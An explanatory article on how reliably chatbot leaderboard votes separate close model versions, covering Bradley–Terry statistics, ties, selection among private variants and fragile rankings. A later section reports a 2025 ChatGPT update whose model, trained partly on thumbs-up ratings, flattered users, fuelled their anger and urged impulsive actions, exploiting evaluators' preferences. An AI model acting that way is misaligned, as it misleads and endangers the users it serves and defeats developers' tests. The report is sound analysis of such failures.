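log odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. A k above 1 means that votes between related models are more lopsided than the gap between their scores predicts. The paper's term for this is decisiveness. In Thurstone's terms, k is √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ₀ is the correlation between unrelated models.

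Bakshi and colleagues used public names and model cards to sort the pairs by lineage before looking at any votes. They labelled 17 pairs as versions of one model, 49 as sizes of one generation, and 119 as other models from the same developer. They gave each label one multiplier, k, because a separate multiplier for each pair could fit any result and so would explain nothing. The main analysis drops ties and uses the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, 1.14 million votes in all.

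The multiplier was 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for models from one developer (1.01 to 1.19). It was larger for more closely related models, as expected if impressions of them are correlated. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions. If that noise already has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between versions is 0.63.

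A simpler check gives nearly the same result without fitting multipliers. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, the researchers compared the log odds in direct votes with those implied by the shared opponents. The two figures come from separate votes, and under Bradley–Terry they should agree on average. They did for unrelated pairs, where the slope was 0.99, but the slope was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from one developer.

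Plain scores predict that yi-large-preview, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, would win 55% of decisive votes against its sibling yi-large, but it won 65% of 229. If 55% were the true rate, a result that far off would occur by chance about once in 400 times. This pair is an unusually strong case, with log odds about three times the predicted value. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. This second example is firmer because it has more votes, though the two Llamas are not closely matched.

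### More ties as well

Two sizes of the same model tie in 43% of votes, almost as often as two versions (44%) and more often than unrelated models (35%). Bakshi and colleagues do not define these rates, but they appear to include votes for "both are bad". Only about 63% of all votes in the log had a winner and entered the main analysis. The remaining 37% is close to the reported tie rates, which would be hard to explain if "both are bad" were counted separately. Some of the 44% therefore probably comes from voters who rejected both answers, perhaps after seeing clearly how they differed.

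Dropping ties affects the multiplier because it removes the prompts where voters saw neither answer as better. To keep them, Bakshi and colleagues used a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, which gives each kind of pair its own tendency to tie as well as its own multiplier. The multiplier for versions fell to 1.21 with every tie included and was 1.43 with only plain ties included.

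| Pairs | 2024 log, ties dropped | 2024 log, all ties kept | 2024 log, ties as half wins | 2025 release, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

Counting ties as half wins lowers the multipliers because it shrinks the margin more for versions, where 56% of votes are decisive, than for unrelated pairs, where 65% are. Multiplying 1.37 by 0.56/0.65 gives 1.18, almost exactly the value in the table. A developer who reports win rates this way will therefore see about half the sharpening.

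### Similar wording predicts the effect

If near-copies are easy to compare because their answers look alike, the similarity of the answers should predict the multiplier even without the family labels. Bakshi and colleagues measured how much each pair's answers overlapped in wording, formatting and meaning. To compare meaning, they used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects.

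In a newer Arena release, with 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, similarity in wording was the best predictor. Each additional standard deviation of it raised the multiplier by 12%, compared with 9% for formatting and 6–7% for meaning. Two versions of a model are 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair, so wording alone would make their multiplier roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times the average pair's. Once the statistical model included wording, the family labels added almost nothing.

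In a 2024 release that includes the text of the answers, formatting predicted the effect best, followed by wording, with meaning far behind. The family labels still added information after the text measures were included. The two releases therefore differ in how much of the family effect surface similarity explains, though in both, surface similarity predicts the effect better than meaning does.

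This fits the idea that a common layout helps readers find what differs. Readers can compare two answers line by line when both use the same headings and list, but not when one gives the same advice in a table and the other in an essay. The lower multiplier for answers of very different lengths also fits this idea. But these are correlations. Related models write alike because they share training, and pairs that receive many coding prompts may have similar answers simply because of those prompts.

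### What sharper votes save

A predicted win rate of 55% is 0.20 in log-odds. Multiplying by 1.37 gives 0.275, or a win rate of 56.8%. This widens the margin over 50% from 5 to 6.8 percentage points, so reaching 90% power takes about 560 decisive votes instead of 1,050. The required number of votes is about 730 at the low end of the multiplier's interval and 340 at the high end.

The additional ties offset part of the reduction in votes needed. Collecting 1,050 decisive votes takes about 1,620 votes in total at the tie rate of unrelated models, and collecting 560 takes about 1,000 at the tie rate of versions. The total therefore falls by 38%, less than the 46% fall in decisive votes.

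| Multiplier | Share of ties | Win rate at a 35-point gap | Decisive votes, 90% power | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated models) | 35% | 55.0% | about 1,050 | about 1,620 |
| 1.10 | 44% | 55.5% | about 870 | about 1,550 |
| 1.21 | 44% | 56.0% | about 720 | about 1,290 |
| 1.37 | 44% | 56.8% | about 560 | about 1,000 |

The effect changes little for the closest pairs. For the two dated releases of GPT-3.5-turbo, a multiplier of 1.37 raises the predicted win rate from 50.9% to 51.2%. Telling apart a pair with a predicted win rate of 51% would still take about 14,000 decisive votes, or 25,000 votes including ties. The developer whose new version won 510 of 1,000 votes therefore still has no reason to think 1,000 was enough.

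The saving in votes also applies only to a win rate predicted from scores. Direct votes between two versions already reflect any sharper separation, so a developer who sets a minimum win rate for those votes in advance needs as many votes as before.

When developers cannot get direct votes between two versions, an estimate through other opponents will be biased towards 50%. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this with their fitted model. If all of a new version's votes came from matches against unrelated opponents, its estimated win rate against its predecessor stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, no matter how many votes it received. This affects developers who test unreleased checkpoints on Arena, because two unreleased checkpoints never meet there. The simulation assumes that the fitted multipliers are right, so it is not separate evidence for them.

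The correction hardly changes the leaderboard as a whole. It moved models by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models changed places.

### How firm the multiplier is

The estimate for versions depends on 17 pairs from 12 families, and nine of the pairs are OpenAI models. The multiplier stays between 1.34 and 1.43 when any one family is left out, so no single family produces the result. All 17 pairs are public releases, and some, such as two editions of Gemini 1.5 Pro several months apart, may differ more than neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. Applying the 1.37 multiplier to checkpoints that differ by one late update is therefore an extrapolation.

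The effect remained when the researchers checked whether timing had produced it. Timing could matter because Arena shows new models more often just after launch, frequently against their predecessors, and because both the voters and the competition change over time. When the researchers gave every model a new score each week, the multiplier for versions was 1.36. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, it rose to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other, which should show no sharpening, had a multiplier of 0.99. The multiplier for versions also stayed above 1.3 when the researchers limited the votes to English, to coding prompts or to non-coding prompts.

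The 2025 release gives weaker support. It has about a thirteenth as many votes as the 2024 release, and its multipliers of 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16 have intervals that reach or nearly reach 1. The interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. In a slightly larger set of pairs from the 2025 release, the multipliers jointly differed from 1 (p = 0.004). The results from the two releases are compatible, and pooling them gives a multiplier of 1.35 for versions, though this mostly reflects the 2024 data.

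Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether multipliers from one period improve predictions in another. They wrote down the procedure before running it, although they had already analysed the data for other purposes. They estimated the multipliers on the 2024 log and kept them fixed. They then fitted scores for the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, and predicted the votes between relatives. The gain in predicting winners was close to zero, and its interval included both improvement and deterioration.

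The old multipliers were too large. The best single value for the 2025 relatives was 1.11, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.28 after allowing for differences between developers. For new releases within the 2024 log, it was 1.10, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.24. Models from the same developer, which have the weakest effect, make up much of these groups, and estimates for versions alone were too imprecise to be conclusive. A multiplier of 1.10 would reduce the number of decisive votes a test needs from 1,050 to 870, which is a cautious figure for planning.

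The failure to show a gain is only weak evidence against the effect, because the test was too imprecise to detect the benefit of such a small correction. For the typical gap between relatives, a 10% change in the log odds moves the win rate by about one percentage point. On 2024 votes held back from the fit, plain scores predicted log odds between relatives that were about 9% too close to even, though most of the improvement from the full correction on those votes came from predicting ties.

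Evidence from outside Arena is mixed. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Thurstone's formula gives a multiplier of 1.31 from those correlations. This is close to the Arena result, and the calculation doesn't use counts of who won. But PRISM contains only two pairs of versions, and the multiplier estimated from people's actual choices had an interval of 0.77 to 2.10. An older dataset of human votes on summaries allows a test with the closest possible pairs, two outputs of the same model. The multiplier there was 1.17 overall but only 1.02 in the larger part of the data, and among pairs of models it fell as the summaries became more similar in meaning. Bakshi and colleagues call that test inconclusive.

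### Sharper readers or pooled prompts

A multiplier above 1 can arise when a leaderboard pools different kinds of prompts, even if no individual reader compares near-copies more sharply.

Suppose half of all prompts ask for code. The old version beats a rival model in 88% of votes on code and 12% on everything else, so it wins 50% overall. The new version is slightly better at both and wins 90% and 14%, or 52% overall. Scores based on these totals predict that the new version will beat the old one 52% of the time. But if Bradley–Terry holds exactly within each kind of prompt, direct votes will split about 55 to 45 on both. The totals understate the difference between the two versions because they combine prompts where the rival is much weaker than both with prompts where it is much stronger, while direct votes compare two versions that are strong and weak on the same prompts.

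Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in an experiment with four language models as judges. On a given prompt, one version's success correlated with its sibling's at 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. They also repeated Debreu's test by adding a near-copy to a choice between two answers. When all prompts were pooled, the near-copy took choices mostly from its sibling. Within single prompts, the shift was less than a third as large, and its interval included zero. The experiment did not test people, but the result suggests that pooling may contribute to the effect.

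Pooling by topic does not seem enough to explain the human votes. The researchers sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic, but the multipliers for related models did not shrink. However, 20 topics are coarse, and readers' tastes could have the same effect as prompts if they favour or disfavour both related models.

The cause of the sharpening matters to a developer who tests on a narrow set of prompts, where there is less pooling and the sharpening could be smaller. It does not affect predictions of a win rate on Arena's mix of prompts.

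### When the difference is hard to notice

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the reader's limited time. Careful reading has a cost, and a reader will pay less attention to a comparison when the relevant evidence is expensive to find. The paper writes the log odds of a vote as

η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference a reader would find after full deliberation, β is a multiplier for attention, and η covers habits such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. An even split can come from a small Δ (equally good answers) or from a small β (an error in one answer that few people check), and votes alone reveal only the product of the two. Halving the attention multiplier quadruples the number of votes needed.

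Bakshi and colleagues take this account to predict that pairs which are hard to tell apart will look less decisive, and they point out that near-copies look more decisive. The conflict is narrower than this suggests, because both models multiply a gap by a number that depends on the pair, and Xing does not claim that similar answers are always hard to compare. The attention multiplier for near-copies should be high if a shared layout makes the difference easy to find, and low if the update changed a fact in the middle of two long, otherwise identical answers.

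The main Arena multiplier of 1.37 also excludes ties, which readers can choose when they miss a difference. Related pairs tie more often, and including every tie lowers the multiplier to 1.21. Readers may well overlook many differences between versions and judge the ones they notice quite sharply.

Xing's analysis of Arena votes supports the view that one score per model is not enough. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any closed loop of models must add up to zero. In Tversky and Russo's experiment they do not, since the larger rectangle beats one of two equal rectangles far more often than it beats the other. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds had this circular form, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. The p-value was 0.008, but it rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half wins. Some of the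 largest discrepancies involved related versions of GPT-4, though Xing attaches no significance to that. Pooling votes over prompts and people could also produce loops that do not add up to zero.

Uneven attention could make the scores rank two versions in the wrong order. In an example based on Xing's, model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and beats C in 60 of 100, while B beats C in 88 of 100 because the difference between them is easy to see. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first, although voters prefer A when they compare the two directly. Direct votes between the versions would reveal the mistake.

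Xing recommends using decision times to tell a hidden difference from a small one. The evidence comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good matches and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so decision time provided information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Reading two chatbot answers is a very different task, and a slow decision there may only mean that the answers were long.

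## The view that leaderboard gaps between close versions are mostly noise and selection

A new version of a model sometimes appears a few points above the old one on a leaderboard. Sceptics attribute many gaps of this size to random error in the scores and to selection among variants, rather than to improvement. Error and selection matter most for closely matched versions, because the real difference between such versions is small compared with the error.

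### One model entered twice

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's practices, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted one checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to the site under two names in March 2025. They did not tell Arena that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

A gap of 17 points predicts that the higher copy will win 52.4% of decisive votes against the lower one, although the true figure has to be 50%. The interval around each score extends about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

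√(11.0² + 10.7²) ≈ 15.3 points.

The gap is therefore 1.1 standard errors. Two identical entries with intervals this wide would finish at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time, and their average gap would be 12 points, so sampling error is enough to explain the result. The four-place difference in rank looks bigger than the gap in scores because so many models had nearly the same score.

Comparing two entries through other opponents takes about four times as many votes as comparing them directly for the same precision. A score based on n decisive votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points, so an error of 11 points corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes. If voters had instead cast all 2,000 votes on direct matchups between the two copies, the standard error of the difference would have been 7.8 points, half that of the indirect comparison. Arena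 offers only the indirect comparison for two unreleased checkpoints.

Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists for release, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 55.4%. It is about 2.2 standard errors, which would arise by chance less than 3% of the time in a single planned comparison. But the researchers describe these as the highest and lowest scores the variants obtained. If they were the highest and lowest of four, for example, equally good models would produce a spread this wide about 12% of the time. The variants may well differ in quality, but this comparison is not strong evidence of it.

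### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1050. Each copy meets its own opponents and voters, so its score is 1050 plus a random error that averages zero. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it publishes the one with the largest upward error. With normally distributed errors, the largest of ten averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, or 17 points if the standard error is 11. The published score would then average about 1067, although all ten entries are the same model.

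| Identical entries | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | In Elo points, at a standard error of 11 | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 50.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 52.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 53.2% |

The gain from entering identical copies grows slowly with the number of entries, and most of it comes from the first ten. It is proportional to the standard error, so four times as many votes per entry would halve every figure in the Elo column, and the gain shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate.

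The table includes 27 entries for the private Meta variants that Singh and colleagues found on Arena between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4. They collected 5,864 battles with an automated script that prompted the anonymous models for their identity, and used the answers to assign each model to a company. They also counted ten private variants from Google and seven from Amazon. Arena's ranking for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. Meta then released one model publicly, and it took second place.

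The researchers could not see the private variants' final scores, so they could not measure how much selection had raised the score of the published model. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation in which the variants differed in quality. Their paper gives two inconsistent results. A summary says that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, while the main text and the appendix put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants. The 50-point figure is the one that fits the appendix's formula:

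gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here σ_true is the spread of the variants' true scores, σ_noise is the standard error and N is the number of variants. With a spread of 20 points, the appendix's example, and 3,000 votes per variant, the formula gives 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for 10. The 100-point figure probably comes from an earlier version of the simulation. Even 51 is somewhat high, because √(2 ln N) overstates the average maximum when N is this small. The exact average for 20 variants with the same spread is about 39 points.

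Much of that gain would be real. A developer who picks the best of several different models gets a model that is probably better than average as well as a score that is probably too high. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the gain divides between quality and luck in proportion to σ_true² and σ_noise². For the best of 27 variants with a standard error of 11 points, the division is as follows:

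| Spread of true scores | Average gain of the best score | Part due to quality | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 points | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 points | 46 | 35 | 11 |

Luck accounts for about a quarter of the gain from picking the best variant when the variants differ substantially, but for most of it when they are nearly alike, as neighbouring checkpoints probably are. A developer who compares 27 such checkpoints on 1,000 votes each and keeps the best may see a gain of 24 points, but only about four of those points will remain in a new test.

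Selection also affects the gap between an old version and its successor, but only if the developer selected one more heavily than the other. If each was the best of ten variants with the same spread and standard error, their scores are too high by about the same amount and the gap is right on average. A company that tests one variant in spring and picks the best of 27 in autumn will see its score rise even if its models have not changed.

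### Arena's reply

Arena's published response disputes several of these claims. It objects that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread, and that the scores of the two identical checkpoints have overlapping intervals. Arena gives slightly different figures for the two copies, 1069 and 1054, which are only about 0.9 standard errors apart. The company is right that noise is enough to explain this result. Singh and colleagues repeated in their conference slides that identical checkpoints can raise a developer's score. They are also right, because a developer who enters a model twice and keeps the higher score gains six points on average at this standard error.

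Arena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 decisive votes per entry, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical entries gains about 14 points. If ties make up 35–40% of the votes and count as half wins, the standard error falls to about 5 points and the gain to 11 or 12. An 11-point gain is small compared with the gaps between unrelated models, but it corresponds to a 51.6% win rate, which is as much as a late update might achieve.

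Arena also points out that the gain shrinks as new users vote on the published model. Votes cast after the selection have no bias in the model's favour, so if the site pools them with the earlier votes, the inflation falls in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. An entry that gained 22 points by luck on its first 1,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more, but only about 1 point too high after 20,000 more. In response to the criticism, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. That threshold would be sufficient for most comparisons, but the 7 points remaining in this example could be the whole gap between two nearly identical versions.

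The dispute over fairness is partly separate from the problem of inflated scores. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that it evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Equal access would stop selection from favouring particular companies, but everyone's first published scores would still be too high. A developer can avoid this inflation in its own tests by choosing a checkpoint on one set of votes and measuring its win rate on another.

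### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without selection, the order of close versions can be arbitrary. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change which of two dated GPT-4 previews, gpt-4-0125-preview and gpt-4-1106-preview, ranked first.

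Trying every possible pair of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the difference between two models' scores. They removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and then fitted the Bradley–Terry scores again without them. The second step confirms each reversal exactly, although the search can miss others. The two votes that mattered most were losses by the 1106 version to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved from second place to first. (One passage of the paper gives the original order the other way round, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

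Under Bradley–Terry, the effect of a vote on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so losing a battle the model had a 95% predicted chance of winning counts almost twice as much as losing an even one. Even so, removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 votes would raise its score by only about a third of an Elo point, while the standard error would be about five points. Two votes could reverse the order of the two previews only because their scores were almost identical, and any confidence interval around those scores would have shown that the order was uncertain.

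Other datasets needed more deletions, as a share of all votes or games, before the leader changed:

| Dataset | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

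Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its answers and its 80 questions were designed to separate models. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench has only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, come from different companies. The paper also finds that a ranking is easier to reverse when the scores are closer, so a wider gap at the top could make MT-bench more robust even if its voters were no better. The basketball data show that a ranking can be fragile even without careless votes.

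Careless voting may still affect results on Arena. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News in *Study: Platforms That Rank the Latest LLMs Can Be Unreliable* that some influential votes looked like errors, perhaps because a user clicked the wrong answer or was not paying attention. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which makes close versions harder to separate. The researchers propose asking voters how confident they are, which would let a leaderboard give doubtful votes less weight.

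A more serious finding is that, in some datasets, removing a small share of the votes was enough to end a model's sole lead in Arena's rankings based on confidence intervals. These rankings are supposed to guard against reading too much into small gaps. Such cases are bound to occur near any cut-off, but they are a reason not to treat a lead as settled when two intervals only just fail to overlap. The test is also deliberately harsh, since it removes the most influential votes rather than a random selection.

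### Successive versions in November 2026

Arena's current text leaderboard has far more votes per model than the Aya experiment. On 18 November, Arena (2026) reported 9.2 million votes on 422 models, and two pairs of successive Claude versions were among the first nine entries. The intervals and vote counts below come from undated Arena tables, one with ties and one without. The match between those tables and the named models is inferred from company, score and price.

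| Version and setting | Score | Votes | Score without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 1523 ± 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 1520 ± 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 1522 ± 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 1519 ± 5 |

In both pairs, the newer version is two points lower, or three without ties. The sceptical view fits these cases well. The difference between the Opus versions has an interval of about five points either way, so the newer one could be anywhere from seven points worse to three points better. For the Fable versions, it could be from about eight points worse to four points better. The Fable entries also use different settings, so that comparison mixes a change of version with a change of settings. Arena's table gives each model a range of plausible ranks, which is 3rd to 14th for the newer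 version in each pair.

Arena would need about 470,000 decisive votes on each version to detect a true difference of two points with 80% power if it compared them only through votes against other models. Direct votes between the two versions would reduce the total from about 950,000 to about 240,000. If each entry's interval is plus or minus five points, as it is for Fable 5.1, the true gap must be about 10 points, or a win rate of 51.4%, for the leaderboard to detect it with 80% power.

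But these intervals also show that any difference is small. Even at the ends of the ranges, the scores predict that the better version would win at most about 51.2% of decisive votes. If direct votes between close versions are more lopsided than the scores predict, by the factor of 1.37 that Bakshi and colleagues estimated, the limit is still below 52%. A leaderboard can therefore rule out a large difference in its voters' preferences even when it can't show which version is ahead.

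Selection among private variants probably contributes little here. Even if Fable 5.1 had gained 22 points by luck on its first 1,000 votes, the error would have shrunk to about one point now that it has over 20,000 votes. One point is half the gap in the table, but well inside the interval.

Other errors do not shrink as votes accumulate. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats converted into battles between two models. The company found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a correction for each bias to its statistical model. The second bias helps both versions in a pair, but not necessarily equally, since Fable 5 joined the text leaderboard in June and Fable 5.1 in September. A gap of two points corresponds to 0.3 percentage points of win rate, so a small error in either correction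 could reverse the order. The published intervals measure sampling error and do not account for errors in the corrections.

Rankings by category are noisier because each uses only part of the votes. By 22 November, Arena listed a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), in first place for creative writing, four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. That category had about 1.5 million votes, a sixth of the overall total, so a model with a typical share of them would have an interval about two and a half times as wide as on the main leaderboard. First place also involves selection, because the model at the top of a close group is likely to be one whose error raised its score.

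Another useful test would compare a compressed model with its full-precision original. Arena's changelog includes several Nvidia models in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, but its entries from May to October 2026 list no full-precision copy of any of them on the same leaderboard. Scores for the compressed versions alone cannot show whether voters notice the compression. If each version had about 20,000 votes, the comparison could detect a 10-point loss but would probably miss a 3-point loss.

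Noise explains why the order of these versions is uncertain, but not why some models several releases apart also have such similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 is only four points above Opus 4.6 on the November leaderboard, although Anthropic released versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between. The interval for that difference runs from about three points in favour of Opus 4.6 to eleven in favour of Opus 5.5, so the predicted win rate for Opus 5.5 is at most about 51.5%. More votes might establish which is ahead, but they are unlikely to reveal a large preference among people who vote on everyday chats.

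## The view that votes miss changes which experienced users notice

A win rate shows only which answers people like, however many votes go into it. An update can change a chatbot's character in ways that win votes, for example by making it more flattering. Supporters of this view expect daily users and professional testers to notice such a change. They would let these people's impressions delay a release even when the votes favour it.

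The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in April 2025 after a test with users gave positive results, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company changed in its April update to ChatGPT and how it checked the result. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, a ChatGPT model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

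OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, as well as safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in a live A/B test.

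The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the positive test results against a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

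The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and gave users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, and three employees said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.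 These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged the problem.

OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before release. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

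### Why more votes would not have helped

OpenAI has not published how many users took part in the A/B test, how long it lasted or how strongly they preferred the new version, so nobody outside the company can calculate the test's power. Still, the test probably wasn't too small. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test on one in a thousand users would have had 500,000 participants. If a tenth of those left one rating each, split evenly between two versions, the test could have detected a difference of about 1.3 percentage points with 80% power.

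A larger test could even have made the wrong decision more likely. Suppose that flattery adds three percentage points to a new version's win rate, while less useful answers take one point away. The true win rate is then

50% + 3% − 1% = 52%

The new version has about a 24% chance of a significant win with 1,000 decisive votes, and a significant win is almost certain with 20,000 votes. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct a preference for the wrong quality.

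The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings in training and lists the same ratings among its A/B test measures. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case similarly describes sycophantic models as models that exploit the quirks of human evaluators and look preferable without improving.

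Selection probably also inflated HH's measured lead somewhat, because HH was the most successful of several candidates. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since one would expect training on users' approval to produce flattery.

Whether the test result was wrong depends on the standard. The users who tried HH apparently liked it. OpenAI regards the launch as a mistake because its Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Public complaints don't show that most users disliked HH. Only 1% of 500 million weekly users would have been five million people, more than enough to create an uproar. Votes count a mild liking and a strong objection equally.

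Users' tastes also remained divided. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A compliment may please a user once and become irritating by the tenth time, and a short test would record only the early reaction. But users began to complain as soon as the update came out, so long exposure cannot fully explain the complaints. People who posted online could also see one another's examples, whereas someone in an A/B test normally saw only their own chats.

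### How much an expert's impression is worth

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automatic tests and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025). The testers were right in this case, but to decide how far to trust them next time, a developer would also need to know how often they object to updates that turn out well. OpenAI has not published that figure.

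As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault of character. Testers object to 7 of those 10, and also to 18 of the 90 sound updates, so 7 of their 25 objections, or 28%, are correct. That is too low to justify cancelling every update they object to. But it is almost three times the 10% rate among all updates, which is enough to justify delaying a launch for a few days to find out what the testers are reacting to.

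Testers can also get used to a fault. After the rollback, OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that the tone team objected to HH but mention no objections to GG. If the team judged each candidate mainly against the version before it, it could have accepted a series of small steps towards flattery without complaint. A side-by-side vote against the previous version can miss gradual change in the same way.

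### Quality declines that users reported first

Developers have documented other cases in which users noticed a problem before the developer's tests detected it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how users began to report worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025. At first the company could not tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. As they became more frequent and persistent, it opened an investigation in late August and found three faults in the systems that run the models.

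The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests, too few for an ordinary preference test to detect. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

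The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the software exclude the most probable next word. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of public notices, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared.

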